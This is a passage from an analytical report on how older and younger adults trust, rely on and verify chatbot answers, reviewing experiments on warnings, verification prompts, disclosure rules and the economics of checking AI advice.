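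Rovira and colleagues also used scenarios, giving eight to each of 86 younger adults (aged 18 to 51, average 28) and 52 older adults (65 to 87, average 72). In one, a car takes its owner to the library without trouble. In another, a car whose owner has a broken foot and can't take over fails to recognise a road closure marked by a small cone and drives through it. Participants rated how much they would trust each car on a scale from 1 to 7.

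The two age groups gave similar ratings on average (*p* = .160), but younger people lowered their ratings more when the cars failed (*p* = .027). Rovira and colleagues read this as a possible sign of complacency in the older group. The evidence for that is weak, because participants were reading a story and had nothing to monitor. The age difference in trust after failures also fell just short of significance when tested separately (*p* = .057). The older participants were not typical of their age group either, since they averaged 26 out of 30 on a test of computer proficiency.

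Older people lower their trust when a malfunction is plain to see. In *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust*, Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022) showed 19 people aged 18 to 40 and 17 people aged 65 or over videos of an automated car approaching across a car park. A light in the windscreen was meant to signal what the car would do next. In both age groups, trust followed the same pattern, rising while the light matched the car's movements and falling after it had contradicted them several times. The older people rated the signal more favourably throughout. With so few participants, the study could have detected only a large difference between the two groups' patterns.

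These two experiments recorded ratings. Others recorded how people used an aid, and they don't show that older adults generally rely on aids too much. In *Effects of Age on Utilization and Perceived Reliability*, McCarley, Wiegmann and colleagues (2003) had 45 young and 45 older adults search X-ray images of luggage. Some participants had an automated aid that flagged 90% of the bags containing a target but also 25% of the harmless ones. The older adults underused it.

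An aid like this is hard to use well. If 10 bags in 100 contained a target, the aid would flag nine of them along with about 22 harmless bags, so fewer than a third of its alarms would be genuine. But when it did not flag a bag, it would be right nearly 99% of the time. A good user would look again at flagged bags and treat the absence of an alarm as strong reassurance. Someone annoyed enough by the false alarms to ignore the aid would lose that reassurance too.

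People can learn to rely on an aid's alarms and its silence to different degrees, and age seems to affect how fast they learn this. In *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, Sanchez criticised earlier research for concentrating on how often an aid errs and largely ignoring when it errs. Sanchez and colleagues had 60 younger and 60 older adults steer a simulated combine harvester while an imperfect aid warned them of obstacles. People who met many false alarms came to rely less on the alarms, and people whose aid often missed obstacles came to rely less on its silence. The older adults adapted in much the same way but took longer.

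Slower learning would be a greater handicap with a chatbot than with the harvester, where errors came often and soon became obvious. Harold's chatbot makes about one noticeable error in 100 answers, so if he asked five questions a week, he would see one about every 20 weeks. Anyone would learn slowly at that rate, and someone who needed twice as many errors to change their habits might take years.

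### Memory and workload

The usual explanation for age differences in how people use automation is that working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, tends to decline with age. Rovira and colleagues describe three ways this decline could lead people to rely too much on automation. A person may fail to recognise an error, may not combine earlier failures into an up-to-date judgment of the machine's reliability, or may notice a failure but struggle to think of what else to do.

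Direct tests only partly support this. In one experiment, older adults with better working memory did better when an aid was right, but as badly as everyone else when it was wrong. If memory were the main protection against a faulty aid, it should have helped most when the aid was wrong. In another experiment, which used a targeting task, younger and older adults did not differ significantly in complacency.

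In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), the 56 younger participants outscored the 74 older ones on every cognitive test except vocabulary, but the two groups reported similar trust in AI. So a decline in memory doesn't by itself make people trust AI more.

A chatbot's answer also stays on the screen, so readers don't need to remember it, but memory matters more when they check it. To find the error in the advice about vitamin A, Joan had to do sums with figures from two pages, and on a phone she couldn't see both at once. Showing the source's own passage under the answer might therefore help older readers more than younger ones, though nobody seems to have tested this.

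Workload is a weaker explanation. Participants in the harvester simulation had to steer while they watched for obstacles, and in Parasuraman's flight simulation people became complacent only when they had several tasks. Someone reading a chatbot's answer about their pension can stop and reread it. Workload increases when the answer is a list of instructions to carry out. In *Helping the Helper* (2026), adults aged 60 and over rated GPT-4o's solutions to technical problems. They were highly confident that they could follow the steps but rated them as only moderately easy to follow.

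### Experience, generation and trust in people

Young and old people differ more obviously in their experience with chatbots. In the study of counterarguments, 84% of younger participants had used an LLM, compared with 12% of older ones. Yet the two groups trusted AI equally, so in this study inexperience did not lead to the distrust that the polls might suggest.

*The Decision to Verify* found that people who were more familiar with chatbots were less likely to find the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, while people with better digital skills were more likely to. Unfamiliarity might therefore protect an older person who has rarely used a chatbot, but weaker search skills might put them at a disadvantage. Lessons that only made newcomers comfortable with chatbots could remove that protection without improving their search skills.

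The effects of ageing are also hard to distinguish from those of generation. A 70-year-old in 2026 has both lived longer than a 25-year-old and grown up without the internet, and a survey taken at one moment can't separate the two effects. Cohn and colleagues tried to separate them by testing whether ratings followed people's exact age or their generation more closely. Generation fitted the accuracy ratings better, but that would happen whenever ratings rise in middle age and fall later, whatever the cause. Separating the effects would take repeated surveys over many years.

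Some changes happen too quickly for ageing or generational differences to explain. Pew found that nearly twice as many Americans aged 65 or over used chatbots in 2026 as in 2024. Most people in the 2024 group were still in it in 2026 and were only two years older, while chatbots and their availability had changed much more.

Another explanation is based on how people judge each other. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Bailey and Leon found that older adults placed more trust than younger adults in people who showed signs of being untrustworthy (*g* = 0.33). This difference is modest. If trust followed a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen older adult would be more trusting than a randomly chosen younger one about 59% of the time.

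This finding might apply to chatbots if older people treated them more like people. Cohn's oldest group rated the system as more human-like than average, but they also rated its answers as less accurate, and the human-sounding voice affected them no more than anyone else. The finding seems more relevant to a fraudster's chatbot that asks for bank details than to one that gives a wrong dose by mistake, because a plausible wrong answer shows no sign of untrustworthiness to overlook.

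### What older people know and want to know

Age can bring advantages too, because vocabulary usually holds up well and people accumulate knowledge from work, illness and dealing with banks and councils. In Nourani's insect experiment, only people with relevant training lowered their trust when the classifier began to make mistakes. In Jones's experiments, people who were sure of their first answer were much better at resisting false claims than those who were guessing. An older person who knows a subject well may therefore be harder to mislead than a younger person who is good with computers but doesn't know the subject.

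Suppose Joan ran a payroll for 30 years. She would notice at once if a chatbot confused gross and net pay, an error her grandson might miss. But some of her knowledge will be out of date. If she remembers an old tax threshold, she may reject a correct answer that gives the new one, or accept a wrong answer that repeats the old one. On a question about a new blood pressure tablet, she may know no more than her grandson.

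Most polls hide the differences among older adults. The 2024 Michigan poll put everyone aged 50 to 101 in one group, although Pew found that adults aged 50 to 64 were nearly twice as likely to use chatbots as those aged 65 and over. In the Michigan poll, women and people with less education or lower incomes had less trust in AI health information. In the 2025 poll, 57% of those in fair or poor physical health doubted that they could recognise incorrect information from AI, compared with 49% of those in better health. People in poor health are likely to have more medical questions, so they have a greater need for reliable answers but feel less able to judge them.

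Older people mostly want to know where information comes from and what could go wrong. In the 2025 Michigan poll, 92% wanted to know whether information came from a person or from AI. More wanted to learn about the risks of AI (81%) than about its benefits (58%). In February 2026, AARP, an American organisation for people over 50, surveyed 1,031 adults in that age group and found that 69% were not comfortable giving personal health information to an AI tool. The most common reason was that they would rather have a doctor explain their health to them (63%), and 57% worried about who would be accountable if the AI gave harmful guidance.

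A technical explanation of how an LLM predicts words would address few of these concerns, and a reassuring label might not help either. In AARP's survey, 34% believed that their information would be protected if a tool said it complied with HIPAA, the American law on medical privacy. AARP calls that belief incorrect, because most AI tools don't have to meet the standards that apply to health care. The interviewee who took "85% confident" to mean that somebody had already checked the answer made a similar assumption.

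### How few have tested wrong answers

Very few experiments have examined what people over 65 do when an LLM gives them a wrong answer. The closest studies leave out some essential part of this question, except for a Chinese trial designed mainly to test safety cues.

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* has a sizeable older group and uses real arguments from an LLM, but the arguments concern moral dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. Older participants were more confident in their judgments than younger ones, but these dilemmas have no correct answer to accept or reject, so the study can't show whether that confidence was justified.

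*Helping the Helper* deals with questions that have right answers, and experts judged GPT-4o's solutions accurate only 69% of the time. The older adults rated whether they could follow the solutions, not whether the solutions would work. Their high confidence would be a good sign when a solution was accurate, but worrying when it wasn't, because they could follow wrong instructions just as easily.

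Denecke and Gabarron showed people both right and wrong medical advice and found that age was not significantly associated with trust (*p* = .33). But only 19 of their 115 participants were 55 or older, so the study provides little evidence about people over 65. They also tested only whether older people trusted the advice more or less overall. To find out whether older people were better or worse at telling right advice from wrong, they would have needed to test whether the gap between people's ratings of the two differed with age.

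Some larger experiments have included older people but were not designed to compare age groups. Warren's participants were aged up to 89, and those in the cheerful-chatbot experiment up to 78. Reanalysing these data by age would be a cheap way to start, if enough participants were over 65.

A proper test would need many more older participants than most of these studies had. Suppose that 60% of younger people and 70% of older people accept a particular wrong answer. If each person judged one such answer, an experiment would need about 350 people in each age group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need fewer people if each judged several answers. The researchers would also have to include right answers, since a group that accepted fewer wrong answers might just be rejecting more answers of both kinds. And they would need to include some topics that older people know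 better, perhaps payroll, and some that they know less well, perhaps passwords, or the result could depend on which topics they chose.

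## Warnings, prompts to check and disclosure

A company could try four ways to stop Harold from taking paracetamol every three hours. It could keep a warning under the chat box that the chatbot makes mistakes. It could put a prompt beside this answer to compare the dose with the packet. It could have the chatbot ask him what he thinks the dose is before showing its answer. Or it could find the error later and send him a correction.

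The standing warning can only make Harold warier of every answer, right or wrong, while the prompt directs him to a claim worth checking. If he stated a dose before seeing the chatbot's answer, he could compare the two. A correction would give him feedback he would otherwise never get, but it might come after he had taken the tablets.

### General warnings

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." In the trial, 186 medical students diagnosed three written cases, read feedback attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other diagnosis, and could then switch. They switched 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. The students gave the advice only about half the weight that people gave advice in earlier research, so there was little reliance for a warning to reduce.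 The cases were also deliberately ambiguous, so the trial can't show whether the warning helps people reject wrong advice.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants in three experiments played clinicians and sorted 60 images of tissue by whether they had more dark or light cells. An AI labelled each image and was wrong on ten of them, all with the same narrow majority of one colour. Participants could have spotted these errors. The table shows how often they misclassified those ten images.

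| Participants | What they read beforehand | Errors where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 175 students, average age 18.5 | 20% of the AI's recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| | 80% of the AI's recommendations are correct | 20% |
| | Nothing about accuracy | 29% |
| 198 online participants, average age 31 | A general warning that AI can be biased and make errors | 17% |
| | No warning | 30% |
| 243 online participants, average age 35 | The same general warning | 32% |
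| | No warning | 35% |
| | The same warning, but no AI help | 4% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the risk of error is better than stressing accuracy. The students' results were in that direction, but the difference between the two wordings was not significant. Only the group that read about errors did significantly better than the group that read nothing, and only on the second half of the images. Earlier experiments by Kim and Song, which Vicente and Matute cite, found no difference between the same two wordings.

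The general warning nearly halved these errors in the second experiment but made almost no difference in the third, though the task and the wording were the same. The third experiment also included people who worked without the AI, and they made about two errors each across all 60 images. People with the AI made about four, whether or not they were warned. The AI was less accurate than its users in this task, which is seldom true when a non-expert asks an AI about medicines.

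Participants followed the bad advice even though most of them knew the AI made mistakes. In the third experiment, more than 80% of those who had its help said they had noticed errors, and on average they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. Among the students, those who had read nothing about accuracy estimated the error rate best but followed the wrong advice most often. Like Ruth in the example of the hundred answers, they knew roughly how often the AI was wrong but did not use that to pick out its errors.

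The warning may have had more effect after people stopped using the AI. In the third experiment, all participants went on to sort images without help. Those who had used the AI without a warning still made its characteristic mistake 24% of the time, compared with 15% for those who had read the warning and 6% for those who had never used the AI. Only the unwarned group differed significantly from the group that had never used the AI, which Vicente and Matute take as a sign that the warning protected people. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this is weak evidence.

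A warning could also make people reject good advice. Vicente and Matute's students, who could see the right answer for themselves, showed little sign of this. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) used harder questions. Its participants, 400 US adults with an average age of 43.5, answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, some of it deliberately wrong, and answered again. One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify it. Another group saw the words the model was least sure of highlighted in red and pink, and a third saw the reasoning without the conclusion.

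The next table covers the logic questions, and counts only cases where the advice contradicted the person's first answer.

| What people saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% |
| Advice with a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| Advice with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Reasoning without the conclusion | 58% | 37% |

The reminder was the only change that significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice. It added almost no time, though people rated the advice as less helpful. The improvement did not appear in the jar task, and the groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly on either task. The researchers had asked participants not to consult outside sources, so the reminder can't have worked by getting them to check the advice elsewhere. It may have made them reread the question.

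*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that general warnings were among the easiest measures to deploy but had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of the studies, by Spearing and colleagues, teaching people to be wary of AI as a source lowered their general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of a particular piece of AI-generated misinformation.

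### Why a standing notice may fade

Bo and colleagues doubt that a fixed disclaimer would stay effective, because people learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test this. Bo's participants saw four pieces of advice, and most finished in about ten minutes.

However, there is good reason to expect the effect of a standing warning to fade. Suppose Harold's chatbot gets one answer in 20 wrong, and he follows the warning by checking every answer. Nineteen of every 20 checks will only confirm what he has read. He will soon conclude, correctly, that the warning doesn't help him tell right answers from wrong ones, because it appears under all of them.

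Bo and colleagues suggest varying the reminder within the conversation, or showing it only where errors are especially likely. Of the two, only showing it selectively would make Harold's checks more productive, though varying the words might keep him reading it for longer.

### A prompt beside the answer

Software could prompt people to check any answer that contains a dose, deadline or legal limit, without having to detect whether the answer is wrong. Suppose five of Harold's next 100 answers are wrong, and 20 of the 100 contain one of these details, including three of the wrong ones. If he checks only when prompted, he makes 20 checks instead of 100 and finds an error in 15% of them rather than 5%. He misses the other two errors, but they are less likely to be about something like a dose. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared how people treat riskier and safer kinds of content,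 so nobody yet knows whether such prompts would work.

A prompt can also depend on the model's own uncertainty. Bo's experiment highlighted words the model might have replaced with others, which is a poor guide to which claims are false. On the logic questions, the highlighting made people follow wrong advice less often. They seemed to follow right advice less often too, although that drop was not significant. Of the three changes, only the highlighting made people rate the advice as less accurate.

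People who doubt a chatbot's answer may still not check it elsewhere. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes people who hesitated over a chatbot's planted errors, apparently suspecting a mistake, and then asked the same chatbot a follow-up question. Harold's prompt should therefore name the packet as the place to check, because "Please verify this" could send him back to the chatbot that made the mistake.

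### Two screenshots and a panel

In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a message beside the chatbot's answer on 200 Chinese adults aged 60 and over, with an average age of about 68. They recruited participants at community centres, in clinic waiting areas and through groups on the messaging service WeChat. About 40% had used an AI chatbot before, and a third completed the survey with help from a relative or an interviewer.

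All participants saw screenshots of two chatbot answers, one about a travel or service decision and one about poor sleep and tiredness. A randomly chosen half also saw a panel under each answer warning that it might be incomplete or might not suit their circumstances, and advising them to check authoritative sources and consult professionals. Labels such as "authoritative source A" also appeared under the answer. The panel was the same under both answers, so it was closer to a better-placed general warning than to a prompt about a particular claim.

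| | Answer only | With panel and labels | Adjusted effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to check (1–7) | 4.41 | 4.72 | +0.29 (0.13 to 0.46) |
| Intention to rely on the answer (1–7) | 5.03 | 4.97 | −0.11 (−0.24 to 0.03) |
| Perceived trustworthiness (1–7) | 5.39 | 5.20 | −0.20 (−0.38 to −0.02) |
| Opened the source information | 27% | 42% | odds ratio 1.76 (0.95 to 3.27) |

The panel raised participants' intention to check the answers without clearly changing their intention to rely on them. Participants understood the answers equally well with and without the panel and did not find them harder to read with it, which matters because the design is aimed at people who may already struggle with small screens. But the survey asked whether participants would look for authoritative sources and consult professionals, which the panel had just advised, so some may have given the answer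 that seemed to be expected.

The share of participants who opened the source information was the trial's closest measure of behaviour. The interval for the odds ratio includes 1, so the result is consistent with no effect. The button was also below the survey questions rather than under the answer, and it opened only a short, neutral note. Pressing it showed some curiosity, but nobody could use the note to check the advice.

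Yu and colleagues also report an improvement in a "trust calibration index". They calculated it by putting both intentions on a common scale and subtracting the intention to check from the intention to rely. A lower score supposedly means less risk of overreliance. But calibration is how well reliance matches accuracy, and the formula does not include accuracy. Someone who planned to check every answer and act on none would get an excellent score even if the chatbot were always right.

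Neither of the two answers contained a false statement, so the trial could not show whether the panel helped anyone reject false statements. The researchers acknowledge that less reliance on these answers might even have been underreliance. The index also adds little to the main result, because reliance hardly changed and about four-fifths of the index's improvement comes from the rise in intention to check, which the main result already includes.

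The source labels are a worse problem for anyone copying the design. Yu and colleagues kept them generic to avoid implying that the chatbot had drawn on particular sources. Yet "authoritative source A" still suggests that an authority supports the answer, and it gives the reader nothing to look up. Random links raised trust in Ding's experiment, and an empty label could do the same. The panel's warning may have offset this, since trust fell slightly overall, but participants saw either both the labels and the panel or neither. Using the labels without the panel could make people less careful.

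### Thinking before reading

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people reason before they can accept an AI's advice, such as committing to an answer first or waiting before seeing the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that such steps reduced overreliance in decisions about nutrition. *AI Watchdog* (2026) concludes from earlier research that they work more reliably than explanations in one-off decisions, but also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of psychiatric patients becoming violent, in which three such designs failed. They failed particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them most.

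Everyone in Bo's experiment answered before seeing the advice, so it can't show what effect answering first has. It did test another way of making people think, by leaving out the advice's conclusion. In the bean jar task, people had to finish the sum themselves to find out the model's recommendation. They spent far longer on the advice, and many ignored it. If any movement towards the advice counts as reliance, people relied on 57% of the bad advice, down from 85%, but only 67% of the good advice, down from 91%. Withholding part of the answer therefore reduces overreliance, but when the chatbot is usually right, it also makes people miss out on a lot of good advice.

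Extra effort is also unpleasant. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people do short writing tasks with six deliberately awkward chatbots. One made them draft their own response before it replied, and another blurred its text unless they held down four keys at once. All six increased workload and took longer to use than an ordinary chatbot, although people also felt the writing was more their own. The study measured memory and sense of ownership, so it doesn't show whether the effort helped anyone catch mistakes.

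The added time may be smaller if the early effort saves work later. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 398 people wrote a short essay on the four-day working week. One group's chatbot would discuss the essay from the start but would not write text for participants until they had stated a position and supported it with an argument. Everyone then looked, without AI help, for errors in eight AI-generated passages.

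People who had to contribute first spent longer writing than those with an ordinary chatbot but less time on the passages, and their total time was not significantly different. Another group got access after a matching delay, regardless of what they had written by then. Those who had to contribute first spent less time on the passages than this group and found errors about as accurately. Su and colleagues recruited the delayed group separately, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Nearly all participants had degrees, and they had four source summaries to draw on before they started.

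Harold has no source summaries when he asks about paracetamol. If the chatbot asks him to guess how often he can take it, then wrongly answers "every three hours", the answer will reassure him if he guessed the same. If he guessed "every six hours", he may abandon his guess when he sees a confident reply, as unsure participants in Jones's experiments often did. Guessing first protects people who know something about the subject, but non-experts often don't.

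A better question for Harold might be "Where could you check this?", which he can answer without knowing the dose. No one seems to have tested that question, but it would suit what some older people say they want. In workshops for *Leveraging Chatbots to Combat Health Misinformation for Older Adults* (Peng, Lee and Lim, 2024), 17 older adults said they wanted chatbots to teach them how to find their way through information and reach their own conclusions. They might still skip the question in practice, for example when they have a headache.

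### Corrections after the event

If the company found the paracetamol error a day later, it could send Harold a message with the wrong interval, the right one and a link to the official instructions. There is some evidence that such specific corrections work. Spearing and colleagues found that debunking the misinformation after people had read it reduced its influence, while the general lesson about AI did not.

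Corrections would also give Harold a better idea of how accurate the chatbot is. He notices only one of the five errors in every 100 answers. If the company told him about half of the other four, he would know of three, and the chatbot would seem 97% accurate to him instead of 99%. That is still too high, but closer to the true 95%. Even a partial record could help, given how little Jones's students learned without feedback.

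Corrections could make people lose trust in answers that deserve it, as a single error did in Martell's study. A company that sent corrections might also lose customers to one that sent none. To reach Harold, it would have to keep his medical question and link it to him, which many older people would dislike.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious from the context. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies this duty from 2 August 2026. The duty matters most for a chat window on a bank's or airline's website, where a customer might think a member of staff is typing.

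American states have written similar rules, mostly for narrower groups of chatbots. California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. New York's law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, requires a notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. Utah requires businesses that use generative AI in consumer transactions to disclose it when a customer clearly asks.

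None of these provisions requires a company to publish how often its chatbot is wrong. Knowing that an answer comes from an AI may not make people check it. Most older Americans in the Michigan poll wanted to be told this, but Logg's participants gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. Blanchard and colleagues expect the effect of an AI label to vary, partly because companies that warn about errors also advertise their products as reliable.

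Regulators and courts have held companies responsible for some of these promises. The US Federal Trade Commission began a campaign against deceptive claims about AI in 2024. DoNotPay, one of the companies it targeted, had to pay $193,000 after claiming without evidence that its chatbot was equivalent to a human lawyer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot. The correct information was available elsewhere on the site, and Air Canada had argued that the chatbot was a separate entity.

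That ruling suggests a company can't rely on correct information on another page to protect it from liability. A notice that limits a chatbot's purpose, such as "not medical advice", may also do little to help users, judging by the disclaimers in Denecke and Gabarron's study. Even people with a professional duty to check AI output may not do so. Blanchard and colleagues cite a database that by May 2026 listed 1,434 legal cases worldwide involving false material generated by AI.

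### Disclosing where a chatbot fails

Vicente and Matute's experiment shows how uninformative an overall error rate can be. The stated rate of 20% was roughly correct, but the AI was wrong on every image of one kind and right on all the others. A note describing that kind of image would have identified all ten errors without casting doubt on the 50 correct recommendations.

In 2023, Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested the effect of telling people where an AI tends to fail. According to Blanchard and colleagues, this helped people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three areas. A chatbot's failures follow less clear patterns, but some are regular enough to describe, such as the outdated figures and misapplied UK rules that Full Fact found. A prompt such as "Check that this figure is for the current year and for where you live" would give a person asking about tax something specific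 to do.

Companies could also publish error rates by type of question, though they would have to decide whose questions to count. In the experiment that Science News described, models scored 95% on written scenarios but did far worse in conversation with members of the public. A company that printed "95% accurate on medical questions" would be reporting a real result from the written test, but its customers would be using the chatbot in conversation.

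## What makes an everyday user's oversight meaningful

Even a customer who knew the true error rate for conversations like theirs would have to decide whether to check a particular answer, and would need a way to check it. F-Secure, which sells security software, polled 1,500 people in the US and UK for its *Consumer AI survey April 2026*. It found that 89.5% felt that the work of checking chatbots fell on them, but 35.5% of users said they rarely or never check answers that sound confident.

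Oversight means watching an AI system's output with the ability to detect errors and act on them. Feeling responsible for checking doesn't give someone that ability, and a person can have one part of it without the other.

### What oversight requires

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person oversees a system effectively only if they meet four conditions. They need causal power, the ability to change the system's behaviour or its consequences. They need epistemic access, enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. They need self-control, which they can lose if the job is dull enough to make anyone's mind wander. They also need fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk.

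Sterz and colleagues mainly had in mind people at work, such as someone overseeing a tool that assesses university applications. For a person using a chatbot at home, the conditions are roughly that they can detect an error, have a reason to look for one, can act on it, and will achieve something by acting.

A reason to check the system is the hardest part of oversight to carry over from work to home. An employee monitors a system as part of the job, while someone who asks a chatbot about ibuprofen just wants an answer. Sterz and colleagues warn of a role conflict when an overseer also uses the system to make their own decisions, and a chatbot user is always in that position. Errors seldom prompt people to check, either. In Kim's experiment with sources, people checked wrong answers no more often than right ones.

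A user can also act without achieving anything. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button. A "report" button under a chatbot's answer is a pseudo-option if nobody reads the reports.

People can miss errors even when they feel sure of their checks. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for its user. Some of the agent's work contained silent defects, which caused no visible failure. Participants who missed them were often highly confident. Some made only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. The error in Harold's paracetamol advice was also silent, because the tablets relieved his headache.

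Under the EU's AI Act, oversight is a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as those that public authorities use to assess benefit claims. Article 14, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, requires companies to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, stay alert to the risk of over-relying on them, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The duties on benefits systems will apply from 2 December 2027, after a postponement that the Slovenian regulator AKOS describes in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

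Recital 13 of the EU AI Act excludes anyone using AI in "a personal non-professional activity" from its definition of a deployer, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows a matching exemption in the amended law. Consumers who ask a chatbot about their own benefits therefore have no legal duty to oversee it, and nobody has a legal duty to train them.

### When a check pays for itself

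Even someone who meets all the conditions shouldn't check every answer. A check is worth making when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would catch the error, *L* is the loss from acting on it, and *c* is the cost of the check, including the person's time.

If a chatbot is wrong 2% of the time, and a $5 check catches 80% of errors, the check is worth making when a wrong answer would cost $500, because it saves 0.02 × 0.8 × $500 = $8 on average. When a wrong answer would cost $50, the check saves only $0.80. The break-even loss is the cost of the check divided by the chance that it catches an error, or $5 / (0.02 × 0.8) = $312.50.

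The loss, *L*, is the average harm from a wrong answer. If bad advice about a medicine does no harm 99 times in 100 and $50,000 worth of harm the other time, *L* is $500.

This simple rule leaves out two costs. The first is the cost of getting the right answer after catching an error. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes this in its formal model, where workers redo the task whenever they catch the AI's mistake. A non-expert may have to pay someone else to do it, and if that costs $100, the check on the $500 question saves an average of $6.40 instead of $8. The second cost arises when a check leads someone to reject a right answer. If that happened in 5% of checks on right answers and cost $50 each time, the saving would fall by another $2.45, to an average of $3.95, and the check would no longer be worth making.

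An 80% chance of catching an error is also optimistic for a non-expert. Of the people in Kim's experiment who opened a source beside a wrong answer, only 37% ended up with the right answer, and some of them would have done so without opening it. At 37%, a check on the $500 question saves at most $3.70, before counting either of the extra costs. In *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, a study of 15 people, access to search results raised the share of right answers that participants recognised from 70% to 77%. It did not help them catch wrong answers, and they accepted slightly more of those, though the increase was not significant.

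Users also don't know *p*, the chance that an answer is wrong. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) assumes that people may see a system's overall test scores or hear anecdotes, but can't see how reliable it is on the question they are asking. Harold thinks his chatbot is wrong 1% of the time, but it is wrong 5% of the time. With $500 at stake and an 80% chance of catching an error, he would skip a check because he expects it to save $4 on average, when it would actually save $20.

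One way around this is to decide in advance which answers to check. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models when people should check an AI agent's work on long tasks, suggests studying mandatory checkpoints before high-stakes actions, however accurate the system seems. A chatbot user could likewise decide to always check a medicine dose against the packet. *When Should Users Check?* also argues that as errors become rarer, checks matter less for catching them and more for keeping users' trust in line with the system's accuracy. That benefit is small for one person, who would need many checks to estimate a low error rate.

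### What sensible people leave uncaught

Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers a day. An error would cost someone $50 in 900,000 of them and $500 in the other 100,000. Everyone knows the error rate and follows the simple rule. Checking an answer costs $5 and catches 80% of errors. The table shows the results at an error rate of 2%, and at 1% after the developer has halved it.

| | 2% wrong | 1% wrong |
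|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Who checks | People with $500 at stake | Nobody |
| $50 errors uncaught | 18,000 | 9,000 |
| $500 errors uncaught | 400 | 1,000 |
| Losses from uncaught errors | $1.1 million | $0.95 million |
| Cost of checking | $0.5 million | nothing |

When 2% of answers are wrong, people miss 92% of the errors, even though everyone has made a sensible choice about whether to check. If the people with only $50 at stake had also checked, they would have spent $4.5 million to save $720,000.

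When a chatbot's error rate halves to 1%, people miss more of the expensive errors. Checking the answer to a $500 question now saves only $4 on average, so people stop checking those answers. They are still better off overall, because they lose less and no longer pay for checks. But a researcher who counted only the expensive errors they missed would think they had become complacent.

A developer can reduce these losses without anyone having to check more. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) analyzes a hypothetical market with two models. Before any checking, the cheaper model is wrong 20% of the time and the more expensive one 13% of the time. Some users lose 1.5 units from a wrong answer and others lose 10. The more accurate model is better overall once the users who lose 10 make up more than about 26% of the market. Below that share, it is better to use the cheaper model and check harder.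 The 26% figure doesn't apply to real chatbots, but the example shows why a developer shouldn't decide how many errors to leave by looking only at a typical user, who may have little to lose from a wrong answer.

### A tablet, a deadline and a murder

Frances is 76, lives alone and takes ramipril for her blood pressure. Her back hurts, so she asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen, and it says she can. The combination can harm the kidneys, especially in older people. She could detect the error by reading the leaflet in the ibuprofen packet, which tells people on blood pressure medicines to ask a doctor or pharmacist first. She can act on it by not taking the tablets, which would fully protect her from this harm.

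Nothing leads Frances to check the answer. It is the one she hoped for, and there is nobody else in the house to ask her whether she is sure. Phoning a pharmacist would take a few minutes, which is little effort compared with the possible harm, but the checking rule can't help someone who doesn't think to apply it. A prompt beside the answer might remind her to check.

An office has turned down Leonard's claim for a benefit worth £3,000 a year. A chatbot tells him he has three months to challenge the decision, but the deadline in the letter on his table is one month. He has an obvious reason to check the letter. Even if the chatbot were wrong only 2% of the time, a check that caught 80% of its errors would save him £48 on average, and reading the letter takes a minute. But he has to notice the mistake within the month to challenge the decision on time. If he notices it in week six, he will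 know what went wrong but can only ask the office to accept a late challenge.

Whether that request achieves anything depends on an official. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses an Indian ration shop where someone was denied food because of Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, and no identifiable person was effectively responsible. A person in that position may see the error but still have no oversight, because nobody will correct it.

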